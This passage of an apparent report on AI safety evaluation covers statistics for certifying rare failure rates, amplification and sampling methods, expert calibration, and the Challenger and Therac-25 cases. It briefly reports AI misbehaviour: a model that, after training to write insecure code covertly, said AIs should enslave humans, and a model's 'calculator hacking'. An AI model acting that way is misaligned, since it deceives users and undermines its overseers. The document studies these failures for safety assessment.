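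A strict threshold also keeps some good products off the market. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) look for the threshold that best balances wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections once applicants have adjusted to it. They check their model against public data on drug approvals.

The argument also does not show that a company's belief is worthless as evidence. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) starts from the observation that a company reveals something about its belief when it chooses to pay for a trial. The regulator therefore learns about that belief without having to ask. In the example with a $100 million approval, a company breaks even only if it sees at least a 1 in 15 chance that its drug works. If it pays for the trial and the drug passes, the company's own prior implies at least a 53 percent chance that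 the drug works. If a useless drug could pass only once in 200 times and an effective one still passed 80 percent of the time, the figure would be 96 percent.

Asking a company how confident it is might not work, because it has no reason to answer truthfully. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes offering a menu of tests at different prices, so that the regulator can infer the company's confidence from the test it chooses. But a company's decision to apply, or its choice of test, reveals its confidence only if tests are expensive. An AI developer that could spend $3,000 for a 5 percent chance at $100 million would apply however bad it thought its model was, so the regulator couldn't infer its confidence from its application.

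### When no affordable number of tests is enough

The main objection to the strict view is that no developer could run enough tests for the rarest harms. Engineers met this problem in aircraft software, where a common target is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate.

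Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who starts with no particular opinion of a system and watches it run for some period without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. They also pointed out that a tester who ends a short trial nearly certain of an extremely low failure rate must have been nearly certain of it before the trial.

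The numbers for AI are similar. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that, by the rule of three, a tester needs three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails no more than once in a billion uses. If a developer could run only three million tests, a prior would have to replace the other 2,997 million. Nearly all the assurance would then come from the belief, so the objection is as much a problem for people who want beliefs to count as it is for the strict view.

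Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of test runs needed by proving part of the program safe. If the proof covers all but one in 1,000 uses, the tester can sample only the uncovered inputs, and three million runs are enough. If it covers all but one in a million, 3,000 runs are enough. Their tool handles fairly simple programs whose inputs follow a known distribution, and nobody can prove a large language model's replies safe in this way.

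A verified permission system around the model can reduce the number of tests needed in the same way. Suppose the system lets an agent delete a customer's database only when the agent has an administrator's password, which happens in one session in 1,000. The developer can then support a failure rate of 1 in a million with 2,995 clean tests of such sessions, instead of about three million tests.

### What a clean result is worth

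Kaur measures the value of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, the probability of that result from an unsafe model divided by its probability from a safe one. A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence. If an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on 1 in 2,000, a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench has a ratio of 0.77. A tester who began at even odds would then be only 56 percent sure that the model was safe. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would leave the tester 93 percent sure.

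Kaur applies this arithmetic to eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven are big enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5 percent when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, but none is when the rate is 1 in 1,000.

| Model's failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Chance of passing 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
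| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 37% |

Kaur assumes these failure rates, so the audit shows what the test sets could detect but doesn't measure how safe any model is. From one of the eight sets, XSTest, Kaur counts only the 250 harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses too much, not whether it gives harmful answers.

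Even with 100,000 independent prompts, Kaur puts the boundary at about 1.4 failures in 100,000 uses. For any unsafe rate below that, a clean result less than doubles the odds that the model has half that rate rather than the full rate. Kaur recommends that people testing for such rare failures look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets. But the figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. OpenAI's tests on past conversations already run to hundreds of thousands of replies, and with a million prompts the boundary would fall to about 1.4 in a million.

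Skilled attackers could get more evidence from fewer trials. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an expert's attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model but only 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failed attack then gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts do when the unsafe model misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the safe one on 1 in 2,000. If the attack worked equally well on both models, its failure would give no evidence of safety. The developer therefore has to measure the expert's success rate against a model it knows to be unsafe. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but hardly ever publish the results.

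Kaur's rule for how much evidence to demand also depends on a prior. It requires a likelihood ratio no higher than 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse a wrong release is than a delay and O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. When a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is compared with 1 in 2,000, 2,995 clean tests give a likelihood ratio of about 0.22. A regulator that considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay, and asks every developer for 2,995 clean tests, is therefore acting as if the odds that a model is unsafe were about 1 to 22. The strict view still uses a prior, but the regulator sets it for all developers instead of letting each choose its own.

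### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

Several groups have tried to get more information from each test so that a developer can estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in its sample. Jones and colleagues measure each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that it causes a failure. If a model answers a dangerous request once in every 1,000 attempts on average, the elicitation probability for that request is 1 in 1,000. They convert these probabilities to a scale on which the highest ones should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They then fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to the number of queries expected in public use.

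They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. The forecasts outside that range must typically have been far outside it, because the average error was a factor of about 50, but the large errors were mostly in probabilities too small to matter much. To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

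The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* examines what happens when the test set lacks a rare kind of query. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast is too low. This happened with real user prompts marked as toxic, where the forecasts for all eleven language models in the study underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050.

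No forecaster can reliably predict a model's behaviour on rare inputs if its behaviour on common ones carries little information about it. In the paper, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part and a large part, use the small part to forecast the worst results in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They let each adjustment lower an input's risk score but not raise it, so that the model doesn't become predictably dangerous.

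In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to be safer reduced it by a factor of less than 6. On the toxic prompts, with the model changed as little as possible, the typical improvement was a factor of 3.3. The training can only help with rare inputs that appear in the large set, so the developer must already have examples of them. The developer is also optimising the forecast, so a regulator that relied on it would need to check it with inputs the developer had never seen.

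### Sampling where failures cluster

Testers can also need fewer tests if they concentrate them where the model tends to fail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were concentrated in certain versions. On one problem about coloured balls, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made 82 percent of its mistakes when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

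Their procedure begins with random versions of a problem, notes which values appear in the failures, and draws those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it estimates the overall failure rate, giving less weight to results on versions it made more likely. If the procedure made a version ten times as likely to come up, a failure on it counts a tenth as much. Throughout, it draws 10 to 50 percent of its tests from the original distribution, so that every version can still come up.

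In the best case, the developer needed 156 times fewer runs for an equally precise estimate, but most of the savings were between a factor of one and a factor of ten. They were smallest where the failures were spread out. Kim and colleagues counted the majority answer from up to 24 attempts. This removes random slips, which a user who asks only once could still see, and so makes the remaining failures cluster more.

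The method's assumption about clustering is fairly safe, because the weighting corrects the estimate on average even if the search has concentrated on the wrong inputs. The risk is that the search missed a second cluster. Only the draws from the original distribution are likely to reveal it, and until they do, the estimate will look more precise than it is.

A bigger limitation for release decisions is that the search learns only from failures. If the first rounds produce none, it keeps sampling as before and saves no tests. Kim and colleagues excluded the combinations of model and problem that failed too rarely for a reliable estimate. A developer whose tests have found no failures has the greatest need to save tests, but the search would help only if the developer could first find some failures, for instance by asking experts to attack the model.

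### Amplifying a failure and reading back its rate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, deliberately make the failure common. They start with two versions of a model, from before and after the training meant to suppress the failure. At each word, they compare the probabilities that the two versions give to every possible next word, which shows how the training shifted them. They then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction, past those of the earlier version, until the failure occurs often enough to count.

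In their main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through the time it takes. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, which does leak. Neither version of the model typically failed in 2,000 attempts. After amplification, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The researchers used the word probabilities in those 124 failures to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changed with the strength of the amplification. They then extrapolated along that slope to estimate the real model's failure rate.

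They tested the method on 41 cases where they could measure the true rate by brute force, which sometimes took hundreds of thousands of attempts. The estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate in 37 cases, including some with rates of a few in 100,000. One of the other four estimates was about eight times too low, for a failure that occurred 8 times in 100,000.

The key assumption is that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line between the amplified model and the real one. As a check, the researchers also estimated each rate by reweighting the same failures, much as Kim and colleagues do. This second estimate doesn't need the straight-line assumption, but it counts only the kinds of failure that the amplified model produces. When amplification produced the wrong kinds, the reweighted estimates were up to 80 times too low.

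The method also requires full access to both versions, so an outside tester would need the developer's cooperation unless the model's weights were public. All 41 cases involved one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts. A developer that wanted a failure rate across all uses would still have to choose prompts that represent them. The developer would also have to know which failure to amplify, so it couldn't use the method to find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of.

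### Trusting a method instead of a model

Each of these techniques relies on a belief about how failures behave, not on a belief that the model is safe. A tester can check that belief by holding out part of the data or by counting failures that are still common enough to count.

| Technique | What the tester has to believe | Rarest failures in the published checks |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | The riskiest test queries and the riskiest real ones fall on the same line | The worst of 90,000 queries |
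| Concentrated sampling (Kim and colleagues) | Failures cluster on inputs that a search can find | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Amplification (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The logarithm of the failure rate keeps changing at the same pace | A few in 100,000 |

This is an advantage over a developer's confidence in its own model. A claim about a method applies to many models, so evidence for it accumulates faster, and people with no stake in a release can collect it. But the record is short. Even if the 41 amplification cases were independent, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at least 79 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of three. A regulator could allow for this uncertainty with a margin, for example by requiring an estimate below 1 in 10,000 when the target is 1 in 1,000.

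The checks also stop far short of the failure rates at which developers most need help. A line that stays straight down to 1 in 100,000 may bend before it reaches 1 in a billion. Nobody can run enough tests to find out, so for failures that rare, a belief about the method is as hard to verify as a belief about the model.

Ordinary testing also relies on a belief about its method, since someone has to grade the replies. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Noisy but Valid* how to certify a failure rate with an imperfect AI grader. The tester first measures the grader's errors on human-labelled replies, then adjusts the pass mark for those errors and for the uncertainty in measuring them. One of their demonstrations used 100 human labels alongside 10,000 automatic ones, with a target failure rate of 25 percent.

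At low failure rates this becomes impractical. Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of good replies. It would flag 1 percent of the replies from a perfect model and 1.09 percent of those from a model that fails once in 1,000 uses. By their formula, people would have to label about 34,000 good replies to measure the false alarm rate precisely enough to tell these models apart, over ten times the 2,995 replies being tested. People could more easily recheck every reply the grader flags, about 30 in 2,995 for a good model. The tester would then need to measure only how many failures the grader misses.

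The incentive problem returns when a developer can choose its estimation method after seeing the results. In one of the amplification cases, the true failure rate was about 1 in 8,300. Following the slope gave an estimate of 1 in 6,400, while reweighting the same 1,024 attempts gave 1 in 640,000. A developer that wanted to release the model would prefer the lower estimate, so the regulator would have to fix the method before the tests began.

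## Whether the people who hold these beliefs are well calibrated

A developer that counts its beliefs towards the target needs them to be well calibrated, meaning that things it calls 80 percent likely turn out true about 80 percent of the time. In the running example, a model that fails at twice the target rate has a 0.25 percent chance of passing the full series of tests. If a mistaken prior worth 2,000 tests cuts the series to 994, that chance rises about 55-fold, to about 14 percent.

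How often this happens depends on how often confident developers are wrong. Before testing, a developer with this prior is 86.5 percent sure that its model meets the target. The table covers cases where developers who are this sure are right less often than they think, and where a Beta(1, b) distribution still describes the true spread of failure rates.

| How often developers who are 86.5% sure are right | Passing models that miss the target, after 994 clean tests | Clean tests needed to get that share down to 5% |
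|---|---|---|
| 86.5% | 5% | 994 |
| 80% | 7% | 1,386 |
| 70% | 11% | 1,791 |
| 50% | 18% | 2,302 |

Mild overconfidence does limited damage here because 994 tests still catch many of the bad models. The damage grows as belief replaces more of the testing. A developer that gave the previous model's 3,000 clean tests a weight of 0.9 would be 93 percent sure of the new model and run only 294 tests. If such developers were right 70 percent of the time, 22 percent of the models that passed would miss the target. Underconfidence does less harm. A developer that says 70 percent when it should say 86.5 percent runs about 800 more tests than it needs to.

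### Asking auditors for a distribution

Most experiments on auditors' priors date from the late 1970s and the 1980s, when accounting researchers expected Bayesian methods to spread. Derks quotes Stewart, another advocate of these methods, on why they didn't. Accounting firms cut their research in this area, universities taught the methods less, and people in the profession doubted that training auditors to use them was worth the cost.

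Abdolmohammadi and Berger (1986), in *A test of the accuracy of probability assessment techniques in auditing*, trained 62 practising auditors and gave them a case study. The auditors used four techniques to describe their beliefs about the client's accounts receivable, the money its customers owed. In the first, an auditor names the balance that has, say, a 25 percent chance of being too high, and repeats this for other percentages. In the second, the auditor says how probable each of several possible balances is. In the third, the auditor gives an equivalent prior sample, and in the fourth, the auditor says how their opinion would change after seeing the results of an imaginary further sample.

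The researchers compared the answers with a simulation of 600 samples, using a scoring rule that penalises the square of each error. The second technique, in which auditors directly judged the probabilities of different balances, gave the most accurate priors. The other three were less accurate, and about equally so. An equivalent prior sample may therefore be a poor way to elicit someone's belief, even if it is clear to a reader. The case study covered only one account, so the ranking may not hold for failure rates near zero.

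Crosby compared the first and third of these techniques on a group of audit seniors, who run the daily work of an audit. The two produced no significant difference in the mean, median or overall variability. But they did produce some differences in the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the probability, and psychologists had found the same in other groups.

That difference matters for a release decision. Two developers could both put the median failure rate at about 1 in 2,900, but one could be 86 percent sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 while the other, with a wider distribution, is only 70 percent sure. Under a Beta(1, b) prior, those two beliefs lead to roughly 1,000 and 1,800 tests, respectively. If the phrasing of the question affects the width of the distribution, it can therefore also have a large effect on the number of tests.

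People's risk estimates also depend on whether they give them in words or numbers. When researchers asked auditors to rate control risk, the ratings were significantly lower in percentages than in categories such as "moderate", and the auditors agreed with one another more when they used categories. But for inherent risk, Stone and Dilla found more agreement and consistency with numbers. Chesley and others found that auditors attach very different probabilities to the same expression, so two readers may also interpret Anthropic's "very unlikely" quite differently.

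### Underconfident about balances, overconfident about errors

Psychologists have usually found people overconfident, but auditors do not always fit the pattern. In *Calibration of Auditors' Probabilistic Judgments*, Tomassini, Solomon and colleagues (1982) asked auditors for probability distributions over account balances and found that they tended to be underconfident, giving ranges that were, if anything, too wide. On the figures above, people who made the same error would run some unnecessary tests but release few bad models.

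*Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found the opposite in a different task, in which auditors reviewed their colleagues' workpapers (the files that document an audit) and judged whether these contained errors. The reviewers were overconfident, and senior auditors were no better calibrated than junior staff on either conceptual or mechanical mistakes.

One explanation is the difficulty of the task. In experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and others, people were most overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on very easy ones. Auditors work with account balances constantly and later learn many of the final figures. They get less feedback on errors they miss, which may never be found. Estimating how often a new language model will do something very rare is more like estimating missed errors than estimating account balances.

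Calibration training helps, but improvement on one task does not reliably carry over to another. Researchers tested 70 intelligence analysts before and after a commercial training course. The analysts were overconfident at first when giving ranges for unknown quantities, and they improved. On a second task, they chose between two answers and said how sure they were. They began underconfident and became more underconfident, though their calibration improved overall. Analysts who improved at one task were no more likely than others to improve at the other. A developer therefore could not use its staff's scores on general-knowledge questions to show that they judge failure rates well.

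Findings about overconfidence in one group may not apply to another. Researchers outside accounting had found that men were more overconfident than women. In *Male and female auditors' overconfidence*, Hardies, Breesch and Branson (2012) found no evidence of this gap among auditors and warned against applying results from other populations to the profession. The same caution applies to using findings about auditors to judge AI developers.

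### Whether auditors' risk ratings track the risk

Audit files show whether auditors' risk ratings affect their work. Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen, in *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing*, used workpapers from one of the four largest firms and found that risk assessments influenced what auditors tested, when and how much. But Elder and Allen (2003), in *A Longitudinal Field Investigation of Auditor Risk Assessments and Sample Size Decisions*, compared audits from 1994 and 1999 and found only a limited relation between assessed risk and sample size. Research from several countries had already suggested that auditors adjusted their plans too little for risk.

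Audit firms' official policies let risk ratings greatly change how much confidence a sample must provide. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts of six international firms. For direct tests of the figures, all six required about 95 percent confidence from the sample in the riskiest cases. The lowest level any firm accepted was 30 percent, when it had rated inherent and control risk low and the analytical procedures were effective. The other firms' minimums ranged from 33 to 63 percent.

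With a tolerable misstatement rate of 5 percent, the auditors need 7 clean items for 30 percent confidence and 20 for 63 percent, compared with 59 for the riskiest clients. To end up 95 percent sure after samples of only 7 to 20 items, they must have been between 86 and 93 percent sure from their other work. The 86 percent figure happens to match the belief behind the 994 tests in the running example.

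Those beliefs are hard to check against the actual errors in the accounts, because a low risk rating reduces the testing that could prove it wrong. If 5 percent of a client's items are misstated, an auditor who examines 7 items will find nothing wrong 70 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent of the time for an auditor who examines 59. When the small sample is clean, the client looks as safe as the auditor expected, and the result may support another low rating next year. A study that compared ratings with detected errors would therefore make low ratings look more accurate than they are, unless it adjusted for the difference in testing. The same problem affects an AI developer that tests trusted models less.

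Auditors also tend to read too much into a clean result from a weak test. In one experiment, auditors who saw a crude comparison of a client's figures turn up nothing unusual rated it as stronger evidence than auditors who saw the same comparison turn up a discrepancy. Their rating fell once they had learned more about the comparison's weaknesses. In a second experiment, auditors relied on the comparison less when they had to list its weaknesses before calculating the result.

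A client's good record can influence auditors even where it is irrelevant. In another experiment, audit seniors learned how accurate a client's past estimates had been, then judged a different kind of estimate, the value of investments that have no market price. The record affected how closely they looked, which was appropriate. But it also affected how they interpreted the evidence, which a panel of audit partners had said they should assess independently of the record. A developer would make a similar mistake by reading an ambiguous reply from a new model as harmless because the last model did well on other tests.

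Auditors may keep their belief even after finding an error, because they can treat a misstatement as an isolated anomaly and not project it onto the items they did not examine. Of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed, one prohibited this. Another said that its auditors did this in fewer than half of the audits that used sampling, and that they did not have to consult anyone outside the audit team. A developer that dismissed a failed test as a fluke of the prompt would be doing the same thing.

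Simulated audits provide more encouraging evidence. Derks cites studies that applied Bayesian methods to well-known sets of real audit data in which researchers knew every error. The methods' upper bounds on misstatement held about as often as they should. But researchers chose the priors, so the studies support the calculation but provide little evidence about whether working auditors would choose good priors.

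### Engineers on questions with known answers

In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke reported a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that should have had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. When builders raised the embankment until it failed, the height at failure lay outside all seven ranges. If the engineers had been calibrated and had judged independently, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. They were all studying the same clay, however, so one unexpected feature of it could have made all seven wrong. A regulator who consulted seven experts about one AI model would face the same risk.

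A larger body of evidence comes from Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, who developed a method for testing experts before using their opinions. Organisations have used it to assess risks such as nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and dam failures. The experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range, set so that the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below the range and a 5 percent chance of falling above it. A calibrated expert's ranges should therefore contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

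Cooke's method then calculates how likely the expert's pattern of hits and misses would be if the expert were calibrated. It combines this score with a measure of how narrow the ranges are, because an expert can be right just by giving very wide ranges. Experts with higher combined scores get more weight in the combined forecast, and those who do badly enough may get none.

Lin and Bier (2008), in *A Study of Expert Overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 ranges from Cooke's database that experts had been 90 percent sure contained the true value, and found substantial overconfidence. Its extent varied between studies, experts and questions, so a regulator could not apply one correction, such as subtracting ten points, to every developer's confidence.

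Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with 320 experts. The calibration scores of 227 experts were so low that a calibrated person would have had less than a 5 percent chance of doing as badly. If all 320 had been calibrated, about 16 would have scored that low. The experts had been chosen for their knowledge, were answering questions in their own field, and knew they would be scored.

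On questions held back from the scoring, forecasts that weighted experts by their scores beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies and lost in the other seven. Statisticians still disagree about how to combine experts' forecasts and how well the weights work on new questions. But the result is a good reason to test experts before relying on them, particularly as neither seniority nor reputation is a dependable substitute.

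For an AI developer, suitable calibration questions are hard to find. The experts could estimate the failure rates of earlier models, if the developer had measured those rates and the experts had not seen the results. Questions about common failures would be easier to write and quicker to check, but someone who is good at judging a rate of 1 in 20 may be unable to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

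### The Space Shuttle

Managers and engineers at NASA held very different beliefs about the Space Shuttle's safety before the *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, described the disagreement in an appendix to its report. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

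The record of past rocket flights didn't support the managers' figure. Feynman cited a range safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early mistakes and for NASA's extra care, Feynman thought a failure rate just below 1 in 100 might be achievable. NASA officials had argued that these figures didn't apply to the Shuttle because it carried people, and so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Carrying people was a reason the Shuttle needed to be that safe, but it wasn't evidence of the Shuttle's actual reliability.

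Estimates of the risk of a main engine failure varied in the same way. NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, the engines' manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The managers running the programme and the company selling the engines gave the lowest estimates.

Before a leaking booster seal destroyed *Challenger*, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if nothing had gone wrong on those flights, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the risk of losing a crew was below about 12 percent per flight. But hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several of them, and officials took the seals' survival as a sign that they would hold again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort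 for the next.

By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions. The chance of losing at least two would be about 39 percent if the risk per mission were 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it were 1 in 100,000. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights, whose risk NASA's analysts later put at around 1 in 10.

Bayes' rule alone would also have done little to correct the managers' belief. A Beta(1, 99,999) prior has a mean of 1 in 100,000. The mean rises only to about 1 in 50,000 after 24 successes and one loss, and to about 1 in 33,000 after all 135 missions, including both losses. Anyone using that prior would have had to discard it after *Challenger*, as the auditing standards require when a sample contradicts the auditor's assessment.

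### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that used software for safety checks that earlier machines had performed with hardware. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

AECL had assessed the machine's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the component failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities. The company put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis, so the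 tree covered only computer failures from causes such as faulty hardware and electrical noise.

Programming errors did cause overdoses. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator entered the wrong treatment mode and corrected it within a few seconds, faster than the software could handle. The machine then delivered a beam with a mix of settings from the two modes. The fault tree gave no protection against this, however carefully AECL had estimated its probabilities.

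AECL made a similar mistake after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but they suspected a small switch, changed the design and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed, because AECL had addressed only the fault it suspected. A developer can make the same error by retraining a model against one prompt that exposed a failure and assuming that the whole model is now much safer.

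Neither case shows how common such errors are. Investigators study estimates after accidents, and if an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is roughly right, there will usually be no accident to investigate. Dozens of other manufacturers may have made equally bold claims that were sound, and these reports would not show it. The cases do show that an organisation can use a very low risk estimate for years without anyone being able to say where it came from. To learn how often such estimates are wrong, someone would have to collect all of an organisation's estimates before the outcomes were known, including those for products that never went on to fail.

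### Forecasts of what AI models will do

Forecasters have underestimated AI models' abilities several times. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, to predict future AI results. The institute scored their answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and AI specialists 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' models did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent.

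The institute found a similar error on a question closer to safety. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), most of the biosecurity experts and superforecasters it surveyed expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had probably reached that level already. A developer who shared this belief would have started with a strong prior that o3 was safe, even though it probably already had the dangerous skill.

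Some forecasts have been more accurate. AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, surveyed forecasters at the start of 2025, and their median predictions for benchmark scores at the end of the year came fairly close. They were extending recent trends by twelve months, whereas the tournament had asked about developments three or more years ahead. Developers' safety judgements usually cover the shorter period, which is a reason to trust them more. But a rare failure may appear suddenly after a change in training, so it may be harder to predict than a benchmark score, which tends to rise steadily.

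Behaviour has been harder to foresee than capability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including that AIs should enslave humans. Experts surveyed before the result became public about what such experiments would find failed to predict it. A developer relying on expert opinion could have assumed that training on a narrow coding task would not change the model's general behaviour.

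Using a model every day does not necessarily correct a mistaken belief about it. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI tools on a randomly chosen subset. They expected the tools to make them 24 percent faster. The tools, which dated from early 2025, made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards the programmers still believed they had been 20 percent faster. A company's staff may likewise form a favourable opinion of a model from months of use without counting how often it fails.

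OpenAI's comparison of predicted and actual failure rates, by Williams and colleagues, is one of the few published records of a developer's safety forecasts. Its prediction for calculator hacking was about 20 times too low. The predictions also came from tests of the new model itself, so the comparison checks OpenAI's measurements more than its prior beliefs. Before testing a model, developers hardly ever publish how likely they think it is to meet a safety target, so outsiders can rarely check how accurate those beliefs are.

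A few dozen forecasts could be enough to reveal overconfidence. Suppose a developer states 86.5 percent confidence in every forecast but is right only 70 percent of the time. An outsider would need about 40 forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the overconfidence. A company that made one forecast for each of six releases a year would take nearly seven years to supply them. If it made a separate forecast for each of 20 kinds of failure, it would have 40 after two releases. But forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together, so these 40 would provide less evidence than 40 independent ones.

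## Whether evidence from one model holds for the next

A developer usually bases its prior about a new model on the record of the previous model or of the process that produced both. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts a record of safe operation only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Under that rule, a retrained model would start with no record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think one could reasonably call this "too Draconian", since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They add that it is hard to say how much relevance the old evidence loses. Statisticians have worked on that problem mainly for clinical trials, where researchers enlarge a control group by adding data from patients in earlier trials.

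### Power priors

The *power prior* is the general form of the discount that Derks applies to last year's audit. The analyst takes the probability of the old results at each possible failure rate p, raises it to a power w between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by a starting prior:

new prior(p) ∝ starting prior(p) × [probability of the old results at p]^w.

For tests that a model either passes or fails, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* gives a closed-form prior for the new model. If the starting prior on the failure rate is Beta(c, d) and the old model failed x tests and passed y, the new prior is Beta(c + wx, d + wy), where w is the weight given to the old model's results.

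The formula discounts old failures as well as old successes. Suppose the predecessor failed 6 of 3,000 tests and the weight is 0.6. A uniform prior becomes Beta(4.6, 1797.4), and the new model needs about 6,800 tests without a failure, compared with 2,994 if the developer ignores the old results. A developer that could choose the weight after seeing those results would choose zero, and so would use old results only when they reduced the number of tests needed. To prevent this, someone has to fix the weight before the old results are known.

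The weight to give earlier data is hard to choose, as *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* points out. A normalised power prior estimates it from the data, but conflicting results can push the weight close to zero, while matching results can raise it only modestly. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, examined two trials of the same drug with almost identical results, 71.5 percent and 70.9 percent. They began by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the close match hardly changed that. They then proved that even a perfect match between two unlimited data sets raises the average weight only from 0.5 to 0.6. When neither model has failed a test, the average weight can reach at most about two-thirds.

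The reason, as Pawel and colleagues explain, is that the weight describes how much data sets differ from one another, and two data sets provide only one comparison. Running more tests on the same two models doesn't add another. A developer needs results from more models to learn how closely its models usually resemble each other.

### Learning from a family of models

Hierarchical models use data from several predecessors at once. Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026), in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, describe the most common version, in which the analyst treats the old and new systems as draws from one population with an unknown average and an unknown spread. The analyst estimates both from the old systems and uses the estimates to form a prior for the new one. The prior is stronger when the old systems differ less from each other.

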